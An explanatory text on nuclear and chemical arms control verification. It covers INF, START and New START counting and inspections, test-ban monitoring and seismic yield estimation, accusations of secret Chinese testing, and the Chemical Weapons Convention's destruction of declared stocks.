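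The resemblance also meant that a closed SS-25 canister at a missile base could have concealed an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could tell them apart without seeing a warhead by placing a neutron detector near the canister and comparing the readings with earlier ones.

The treaty let each side remove and keep a missile's nuclear device and guidance system before destroying the missile.

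### START I and warheads on paper

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, required both sides to cut their long-range forces. It limited each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers that carry weapons to their targets) and 6,000 warheads.

The 6,000 was an accounting figure. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18, and multiplied it by the number of deployed missiles of that type. Inspectors examined selected missiles to check that none carried more than its assigned number. The two sides also exchanged recordings of the radio signals that missiles transmit during test flights, which help analysts work out how many warheads a missile can release.

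Two later agreements did less. START II (1993) would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. A short treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads but created no inspections of its own.

Baker finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I or New START, but knows of at most a few attempts at serious violations, so the sample is small.

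### Why inspectors do not verify warheads directly

No American–Russian treaty has required inspectors to confirm that a particular object is a nuclear warhead and then follow it until its owner takes it apart. Inspectors could identify a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal how much nuclear material it contains and how that material is arranged, which both governments keep secret. A crude measurement would protect the design, but a country might be able to cheat by presenting a lump of plutonium in a box.

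Engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the full measurement and displays only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green every time. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002, but no treaty has used it.

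In 2014 physicists at Princeton proposed a way to check warheads without recording their secret design. Inspectors pass neutrons through the object onto a bank of detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. Those equal totals reveal nothing about the warhead's design, while a fake produces uneven ones. To prevent the host from choosing starting counts that suit a fake, the inspectors decide at random which detectors to use on the object and which on a reference warhead they already trust, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile. Researchers have demonstrated the idea on metal cubes.

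Even a perfect test of this kind would cover only the warheads that a state chooses to present. To rule out a hidden stock, inspectors would need to know how much nuclear material the state had ever produced, and the state itself may not know exactly. When the United States published a history of its plutonium in 1996, its records and its measured stocks differed by about 2.8 tonnes. That is enough for about 350 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per weapon, though measurement errors and waste probably explain most of the gap.

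### How New START worked

New START avoided most of these problems by counting only the warheads on deployed missiles. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and a total of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers at 800, whether deployed or not, so that neither side could keep hundreds of empty silos ready for use.

Twice a year each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, a code of letters and numbers. Each side had to notify the other when it moved a missile to another base, sent one for repair or destroyed one, and the two had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Each government could therefore follow an individual missile from the factory to its destruction. An inspector who found a missile whose code did not match the database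 would have evidence of a violation.

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after they arrived in the country. The host soon had to stop moving missiles and bombers there. At a missile base, it also had to tell the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile. The host opened it with covers over the warheads to hide their shape, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

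Inspectors can detect widespread cheating even if they open only one missile per visit. Suppose a state had overloaded one missile in ten, and inspectors opened ten missiles chosen at random in a year. The chance of missing every overloaded missile would be 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so inspectors would have a 65% chance of catching the state in the first year and an 88% chance within two. If the state overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chance in the first year would fall below 10%, but so few extra warheads would hardly alter the military balance. In practice the odds were somewhat lower, because some of the ten visits went to bomber bases.

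### The bomber counting rule

The count was least accurate for bombers, because New START counted each one as a single warhead. The example below uses 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers, which is how the United States planned to divide its 700 delivery vehicles. The warhead numbers for the missiles are simplified.

| | Number | Warheads under the counting rule | Warheads if each bomber carries 16 |
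|---|---|---|---|
| **Land-based missiles, 1 warhead each** | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| **Submarine missiles, 4 warheads each** | 240 | 960 | 960 |
| **Heavy bombers** | 60 | 60 | 960 |
| **Total** | 700 | 1,420 | 2,320 |

On paper this force is 130 warheads below the ceiling. Fully loaded, it could deliver 770 more than the ceiling.

The rule was practical because bombers on both sides were normally parked without nuclear weapons aboard, so inspectors who counted actual loads would have found none. A more accurate count would have required access to the bunkers where air forces store bombs and cruise missiles. Negotiators had also often treated bombers more leniently than missiles because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are therefore less suited to a surprise attack. START I had counted most American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads each. If the 60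 bombers in the example were of that kind, counting them this way would raise the total to 1,960.

### What the limits left out

New START did not restrict warheads in storage. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the American stock at 5,042 warheads and the Russian stock at 5,420 in January 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *APEC summit opens in Shenzhen ahead of Xi-Trump-Putin talks*. If each side had 1,550 deployed, about 3,500 American and 3,900 Russian warheads were outside the ceiling. Some were retired and awaiting dismantlement, but others were in reserve, and many missiles had room for them. In the example above, each submarine missile carries four warheads, but the American Trident II can carry eight. Loading eight on each would add 960 warheads without any new missiles.

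The ceiling also left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States. New types of weapon were harder to cover because the treaty's definitions were written for familiar kinds of missiles and bombers. Russia's Avangard, a glider that a long-range missile carries to high speed, fell within the limits because its missile did. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, did not fit the definitions. Either side could raise a new kind of weapon in a joint commission, but the treaty did not oblige the other side to agree to limits on that weapon.

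Other nuclear-armed states also remained free to build, and American officials came to cite this as a reason for leaving or replacing these treaties.

### Two American withdrawals

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and left in June 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War and prevented the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or hostile "rogue states". He did not accuse Russia of cheating. President Putin called the decision a mistake. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

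The dispute over defences has since grown. In a joint statement reported in ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025), China and Russia objected to Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system that would include interceptors in orbit. They argued that the plan amounts to denying the link between offensive and defensive arms, on which the ABM Treaty was based.

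The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019 because it said Russia had cheated. From 2014 it had accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 the director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, said that Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then at shorter range from a mobile one. Neither test alone looked like a violation, but together, he said, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile of forbidden range. Russia denied this and said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. American officials also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built large numbers of missiles in the same range.

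INF inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States relied on intelligence to argue that a Russian missile violated the treaty. It detected what it considered a violation at least five years before it withdrew, but it did not persuade Russia to give up the missile.

### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He argued that the two countries had signed their earlier treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, but it stopped supplying the data the United States needed to check this, and the United States then withheld its own. By the start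 of 2025, the State Department could say only that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit during 2024 and might at times have exceeded it slightly.

New START expired in February 2026. The half-century of limits before that included a long gap for offensive weapons, because SALT I expired and SALT II never took effect. Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026), two American arms control specialists, credit this point to Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, in their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*.

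Putin offered to observe New START's main numerical limits for another year, but not its definitions or inspections. Lewis argues that each side could then decide for itself what to count. His example is the Oreshnik, a Russian missile now in Belarus. Russia calls it intermediate-range, which would put it outside New START. But if it can fly more than 5,500 km, it is a long-range missile, and New START banned both sides from basing those abroad. Lewis also expected American submarines to return to port and leave with more warheads. He believed the United States could fairly easily reopen the missile tubes it had disabled to meet the treaty's limits, and without inspections Russia would not know.

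It is uncertain whether the two governments ever informally agreed to keep the limits. Lewis and Stein discuss press reports of a six-month handshake deal, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that no tacit understandings remained after the expiry either. According to Kommersant, the United States was not interested in Putin's offer because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China expanded. In June 2026 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw American signals that the two countries might discuss some of these issues without China (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков: Россия фиксирует сигналы от США*, 2026). He added that no such dialogue was taking place. By August, six months after the expiry, Russia saw no point in making further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

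### Why a three-way treaty is harder

The United States wants China in the next treaty because it has to deter China and Russia at the same time. A ceiling agreed with Russia alone would limit American forces against both while China kept building. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*, which also quotes President Trump's prediction that China will catch up with the United States within ten years. SIPRI counted 620 Chinese warheads in January 2026, so China would have to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 in four years. At that pace it would have roughly 1,570 in 2036, which is close to New START's ceiling for deployed weapons but less than a third of the present American stock.

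China's government has refused three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia since 2019. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry calls the demand that China join unreasonable and unrealistic because the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger. China proposes instead that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Such a promise would not reduce any arsenal, and no inspector could verify it in advance.

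Russia has its own objections to a three-way deal. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once ran the Russian defence ministry's treaty department, told Averre in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* that arms control should be an agreement between equals. If China joins, he argues, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should join too. He points out that Russia aims its deterrent at the United States, Britain and France, while China worries about the United States and India. He also doubts that inspections could be fair between arsenals of very different sizes, since Britain could inspect all of Russia's forces in return for access to a few submarines.

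### The Shenzhen summit

Trump called for three-way negotiations with Russia and China in September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*). On 19 November he met Xi and Putin during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on a reduction treaty (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

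The declaration brought China into a joint text on nuclear weapons with the United States and Russia, which some observers had doubted would happen. But it commits the three countries to less than the framework Gottemoeller had suggested to Averre before the summit, under which they would pursue disarmament talks without setting ceilings or dates. Trump said afterwards that an agreement to limit weapons would be hard to reach but that he would keep raising it (The Straits Times, *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear*, 2026). The next day Ryabkov called the declaration a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with or without China (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*, 2026).

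The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could begin by warning one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily notified the United States before its submarine missile tests in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious proposal is a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, the same number as in New START. The paper cites Lewis's judgement that China would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has.

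A limit on delivery vehicles would therefore require little of China, and the United States and Russia could check China's compliance roughly as they checked SALT I, by counting launchers from space. Checking the United States and Russia would be harder. New START allowed each of them up to 800 launchers and bombers, and satellite images don't show which silos and submarine tubes are empty.

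## What does a test ban prevent, and can cheating be detected?

New START let the United States and Russia replace old warheads with better ones. A test ban makes such improvements harder, because a government cannot set off a new design to see whether it works.

### What a state learns from an explosion

The simplest nuclear bomb fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. American scientists trusted this design enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test, and South Africa later built six bombs of the same kind without exploding any. A test ban would not have stopped either country from building these bombs. A plutonium bomb is harder to get right, because chemical explosives have to squeeze the metal evenly from every side. The United States tested that design before using it on Nagasaki.

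Thermonuclear weapons, which make up most of today's arsenals, are harder still. A fission bomb goes off first, and its energy compresses and ignites a second stage that contains fusion fuel. Early calculations were a poor guide to the yield (the energy an explosion releases). In March 1954 American scientists expected about 6 megatons from a test called Bravo and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. A different device tested a few weeks later gave only about a tenth of its expected yield.

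Under a test ban, a state new to nuclear weapons can probably still build a crude bomb, but it would struggle to make one small enough for a missile or to develop thermonuclear weapons. An experienced state takes a risk if it departs far from its proven warheads.

States also test for safety. A crash or fire may set off a warhead's chemical explosive at a single point, and designers want to be sure this will not cause a nuclear explosion. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German foreign policy institute, lists other purposes, including exposing satellites and missile parts to radiation and, for newer nuclear powers such as Pakistan and North Korea, sending a political signal. A complete ban prohibits all of these tests, including those that would make weapons safer.

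### From a moratorium to a complete ban

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban in Geneva, though no treaty required them to. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961. By early November it had exploded more than fifty devices, including the largest in history at about 50 megatons. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been working on it during the moratorium.

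Public alarm about fallout led the same three countries to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. The parties left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but its parties moved their tests underground and continued to develop new warheads. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

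In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.) The limit prevented full-scale tests of the largest warheads but still allowed a great deal of weapons development. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, and according to SWP each side carried out about 300 more underground tests before then.

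The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Negotiations on a complete ban, the CTBT, began in Geneva in January 1994. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an anti-nuclear physicians' group, recounts that France and China strained the talks by announcing that they needed more tests to collect data before they could stop. India blocked consensus in 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

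The CTBT sets no minimum yield. The five nuclear-weapon states understand it to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, or supercritical, chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. If each fission causes an average of 0.9 more, one initial fission leads to about ten in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes two more, the number doubles every generation, and about eighty generations are enough for an explosion the size of Hiroshima. Physicists can define the boundary precisely, but an experiment just above it may release less energy than the chemical explosive used to start it, and nobody could tell from a distance which side of the boundary it was on.

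### Four kinds of sensor

The CTBT's International Monitoring System, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs from Vienna, will have 337 facilities when complete. In February 2026, 307 were certified and working, according to CTBTO head Robert Floyd (2026).

Seismic stations, about half of the network, record vibrations in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce relatively strong shear waves. Depth also helps analysts tell explosions from earthquakes, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

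Hydroacoustic stations detect explosions in the ocean. Sound travels so well through water that the system needs only eleven of these stations. Sixty infrasound stations detect explosions in the atmosphere by measuring small changes in air pressure at frequencies too low for people to hear.

The other eighty stations monitor the air for radionuclides, the radioactive products of a nuclear explosion. They draw air through filters that catch particles, and half of them are also meant to measure xenon, a gas that can seep out of the ground after an underground test. Sixteen laboratories analyse samples. Radionuclides help distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one, which shakes the ground in much the same way. After North Korea's first test in 2006, xenon reached a station in northern Canada about two weeks later. After its second test in 2009, the network found none, although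 the seismic signal was clear.

The system has detected all six North Korean tests. It can also help clear a country suspected of testing. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that Floyd rejected persistent social media claims that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from its magnitude, a logarithmic measure of ground motion. A published relation for hard rock is

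m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. For 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45. For 150 kilotons the logarithm is about 2.18, which gives 4.45 + 1.63, or about 6.1. An explosion of 500 tonnes (0.5 kilotons) comes out at about 4.2.

Multiplying the yield by ten adds only 0.75 to the magnitude, so an error of 0.2 in the magnitude makes the estimated yield wrong by a factor of nearly two.

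The numbers in the formula also depend on the local rock. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves, and one published formula for the American test site there is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y). A 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada would register about 5.7. The first formula fits the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, where the same explosion would register about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that Soviet test would estimate more than 450 kilotons and wrongly conclude that the explosion was over three times the legal limit.

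Disagreements of this kind helped to delay the 150-kiloton treaty. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it was stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site from close by, using a cable that the expanding blast crushed. Both sides could then check their seismic estimates against the measured yields, and a new verification agreement followed in 1990.

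### Hiding a small or muffled explosion

The CTBTO's network can identify a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more anywhere in the world. Its designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes. Robert Floyd told Kommersant in November 2026 that the limit would probably keep falling, but that the network would never register explosions with yields close to zero. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025), he had promised, without that qualification, that the system would detect any nuclear weapon test anywhere.

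Around known test sites, analysts can detect explosions much smaller than 500 tonnes because they can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites two experts at an American weapons laboratory who think this may reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less. But analysts may detect a signal that is too weak to show what caused it.

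A state can weaken the seismic signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, rock surrounds the device closely and carries away much of the shock. In a cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and pushes on the walls more gently. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. For harder rock, a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences put the factor at 20 to 40. At those factors, an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons could look like one of 500 tonnes.

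A large enough cavity is hard to dig. Fully muffling a 1-kiloton explosion in deep salt takes a cavity about 25 metres in radius, which means removing some 65,000 cubic metres of material. The volume grows in proportion to the yield, so 10 kilotons would need about 650,000 cubic metres. The state would have to hide the digging from satellites and keep radioactive gas from escaping. It also couldn't be sure in advance how well the cavity would muffle the explosion, and a mistake could expose the test. Decoupling is much more practical for explosions of a few hundred tonnes.

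Tests of that size still have some military value. Liang reports the Academies' view that explosions below 100 tonnes are useful for safety tests and for simple low-yield fission weapons. With tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton, a state could improve how a bomb compresses its plutonium and check some new designs. An experienced state would probably learn more, because it could compare the result with its earlier full-scale explosions.

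The United States is trying to get better at detecting muffled tests. On 30 September 2026 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada and measured the effects with seismometers, infrasound sensors and gas samplers. NNSA (2026) said it would use the data to improve the models analysts rely on.

### The event of 22 June 2020

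In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests, in a speech reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said that China had conducted one test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to conceal its tests, and had prepared for explosions with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He also repeated an American finding that Russia had carried out supercritical tests, but gave no dates or places for them.

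Russia and China deny the accusations. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the claim about China groundless and a pretext for the United States to start testing again.

The CTBTO first responded, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but they were far below 500 tonnes and the data were not enough to determine their cause.

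An American official put the magnitude at 2.75, which the hard-rock formula converts to about 5 tonnes. The State Department's estimate is 10 tonnes. Both figures are rough, because seismologists derived such formulas from much larger explosions. If China had used decoupling to muffle the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the State Department's estimate would imply a real yield of 200 to 400 tonnes. SWP considers that strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. But the larger yield assumes that China used decoupling, which is part of what the evidence is supposed to show. Without decoupling, the yield was about 10 tonnes, which chemical explosives could produce.

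SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. A cavity would collapse where the explosion had been, and the coordinates in Floyd's statement place the two events about 60 km apart. That doesn't rule out a collapse, because the estimated position of such a weak event can be wrong by tens of kilometres. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found strong compressional waves of the kind an explosion makes. It warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it, and it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

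Satellite images show new tunnels, boreholes and roads at Lop Nur, China's test site, but there has been similar construction at the American and Russian sites. The United States may have secret intelligence that strengthens its case. On the public evidence, a Chinese nuclear test is possible but unproven, and the case against Russia is weaker because there is no specific event to examine.

Under the CTBT, a party could request an on-site inspection to investigate a suspected test. If 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, signs of digging and aftershocks. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, but no real inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force.

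Governments could agree on a more modest measure before then. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then headed the NNSA, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's underground experiments with radiation detectors. The Biden administration also invited observers from the other four nuclear-weapon states to the Nevada site. China and Russia declined, according to SWP.

### The nine missing ratifications

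The CTBT cannot take effect until 44 specific states ratify it. Britain, Russia and China insisted that these include the states most likely to test. Critics warned in 1996 that this could prevent the treaty from ever taking effect, because any one of the 44 could block it.

Of the nine states whose ratifications are still missing, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same legal status as the United States. It remains a signatory and hosts 32 of the network's facilities. Floyd told Kommersant that Russia still runs them and sends their data to Vienna.

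The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep its warheads safe and reliable without testing, or that it could catch Russia or China cheating. The monitoring network and the methods for maintaining warheads have both improved greatly since then, but no president has asked the Senate to vote again.

A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose before it enters into force. In 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states said that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the purpose of the test ban treaty. The duty ends once a state makes clear that it does not intend to join. Kommersant notes that the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, which gives American lawyers an argument that the United States is no longer bound.

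### Threats to test again

In late October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon played down the announcement. DiNanno later said that Trump was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. The American moratorium allows a return to testing if another state tests, so the accusations against Russia and China could also serve as a legal justification for resuming tests.

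Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that by September 2026 the administration had taken no active steps toward an explosive test, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. Under a directive from the Clinton years, a basic test with few instruments would take six to ten months to prepare. A fully instrumented test would take two to three years.

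Russia says it will test if the United States does. *Захарова: заявление Трампа о ядерных испытаниях — угроза мораторию* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes the foreign ministry as calling Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium, which Russia says it still observes. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that in November Russia's envoy in Vienna promised "adequate and proportionate" countermeasures if any country tested. Floyd fears that a test by one major power would set off a chain of others, including some by states that have never tested.

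### Testing without a nuclear explosion

Experienced states can learn a lot about their warheads without breaking the CTBT. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress a piece of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They record how the metal moves and feed the measurements into computer models of a whole warhead. The United States has carried out 34 such experiments since 1992 and plans three a year by the end of the decade. Fission in each experiment releases about as much energy as 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

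Scientists study other stages of the explosion with other machines. One at Los Alamos takes X-ray pictures of mock warheads as they implode, and giant lasers in California briefly create the heat and pressure needed for fusion. SWP puts the programme's cost at $10 billion to $16 billion a year. Every year the heads of the weapons laboratories must certify that the stockpile is sound.

Scientists check computer models of nuclear weapons against data from past explosions, so a state that tested often has a lasting advantage. The United States has data from 1,054 tests, and Russia inherited data from 715 Soviet tests. China carried out only 45, with poorer instruments. In 1996, critics argued that computer simulation would let the leading nuclear powers improve their weapons while everyone else accepted a ban.

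Simulation can confirm that an old warhead still works after a part has aged or changed slightly, but it becomes less reliable the more a design differs from those the state has exploded. So a ban still slows the development of new warheads, even for the United States.

American advocates of testing argue that plutonium parts are ageing and that models built on Cold War data can't guarantee that the new generation of warheads will work. SWP replies that no urgent problem with the weapons currently requires an explosive test. Modern experiments can show why a weapon works, while a full test mainly shows that it does. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States tested, other countries would test too and use the chance to catch up. China would probably gain the most, since it has the least data, so the United States has a selfish reason to keep the ban.

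### Flight tests and satellites

Governments have also tried to stop other weapons at the testing stage. In 1968 the United States began flight tests of the multiple-warhead missiles that later undermined the SALT I freeze. Some senators and scientists called for a ban on these tests before the United States or the Soviet Union finished developing the technology. Radar could detect warheads separating in flight, and generals would not rely on an untested missile. The ban had to come before deployment because satellites could not identify multiple-warhead missiles once they were deployed.

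The two governments discussed a ban in 1970, but each proposed the version that suited it. The United States offered to ban flight tests and deployment, which would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up because it had not yet tested such missiles. The offer also required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union was known to oppose. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow testing. This would have let it catch up while stopping the United States from using what it had already developed.

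The American armed forces also wanted the new missiles in order to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and began deploying them in June 1970. The Soviet Union tested its own three years later. Its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so a technology in which the United States had led now threatened American missile silos. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser at the time, later said he wished he had thought the consequences through more carefully.

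A more recent effort aims to stop tests of missiles that destroy satellites. In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own old satellites and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of these missiles, and more than thirty countries have since made the same pledge. That December, 155 states voted for a UN resolution supporting such pledges. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. Those three and the United States are the only countries to have destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from the ground or sea.

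Violations of the pledge would be easy to detect, because military radars and civilian observers track the debris. But the pledge is voluntary and covers only tests that destroy a target. A state can keep its anti-satellite missiles and practise with near misses or by aiming at an empty point in space. The United States had already shown that it could hit a satellite, so it gave up little by promising to stop. The pledge limits debris more than it limits the weapon, just as the 1963 treaty mainly limited fallout.

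## Can one ban bind states with and without the weapon alike?

A universal prohibition, unlike the NPT and the test ban, lets no party keep the weapon. A holder that joins must declare its stock and destroy it, so inspectors must watch the destruction and look for signs that any party is hiding weapons or making new ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does both.

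### Lists of chemicals and visits to factories

The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of poison gases, so it also covers gases invented later. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds a type and amount that suit that use. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but chlorine put in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

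Inspectors cannot measure a chemical's intended purpose, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what states must declare and which plants inspectors visit.

| | Examples | Peaceful uses | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none beyond research, medicine and testing protective equipment | A state may hold at most 1 tonne in total |
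| **Schedule 2** | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | For most ingredients, declaration above 1 tonne a year at a plant and inspection above 10 tonnes |
| **Schedule 3** | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and other bulk products | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year at a plant and inspection above 200 tonnes |

Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but manufacturers now use so much of it that a strict limit would shut down part of the plastics industry. Inspectors may also visit plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because owners could convert some of these plants to weapons production. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year.

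Routine visits cover only the plants that a state has declared. The convention also lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if 31 members vote to do so within twelve hours. Under the CTBT, by contrast, the executive council would have to approve an inspection before it could begin.

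No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Four and a half days may be long enough to clean a small laboratory, and an inspection that found nothing would help the accused state. Governments may also fear that a rival would retaliate by demanding to inspect one of their military sites.

### The destruction of declared stocks

Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, of which Russia held some 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Burning or neutralising the agents safely took much longer than the negotiators had planned. The final, extended deadline was April 2012, but Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky in July 2023. The other parties tolerated the delay, probably because OPCW inspectors could see the stocks shrinking.

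The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only treaty that has rid the world's largest holders of an entire class of weapon under international inspection. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could confirm only that states had destroyed the weapons they declared.

### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 foreign ships had taken them away for destruction. But inspectors found traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and international investigators concluded that government forces had kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

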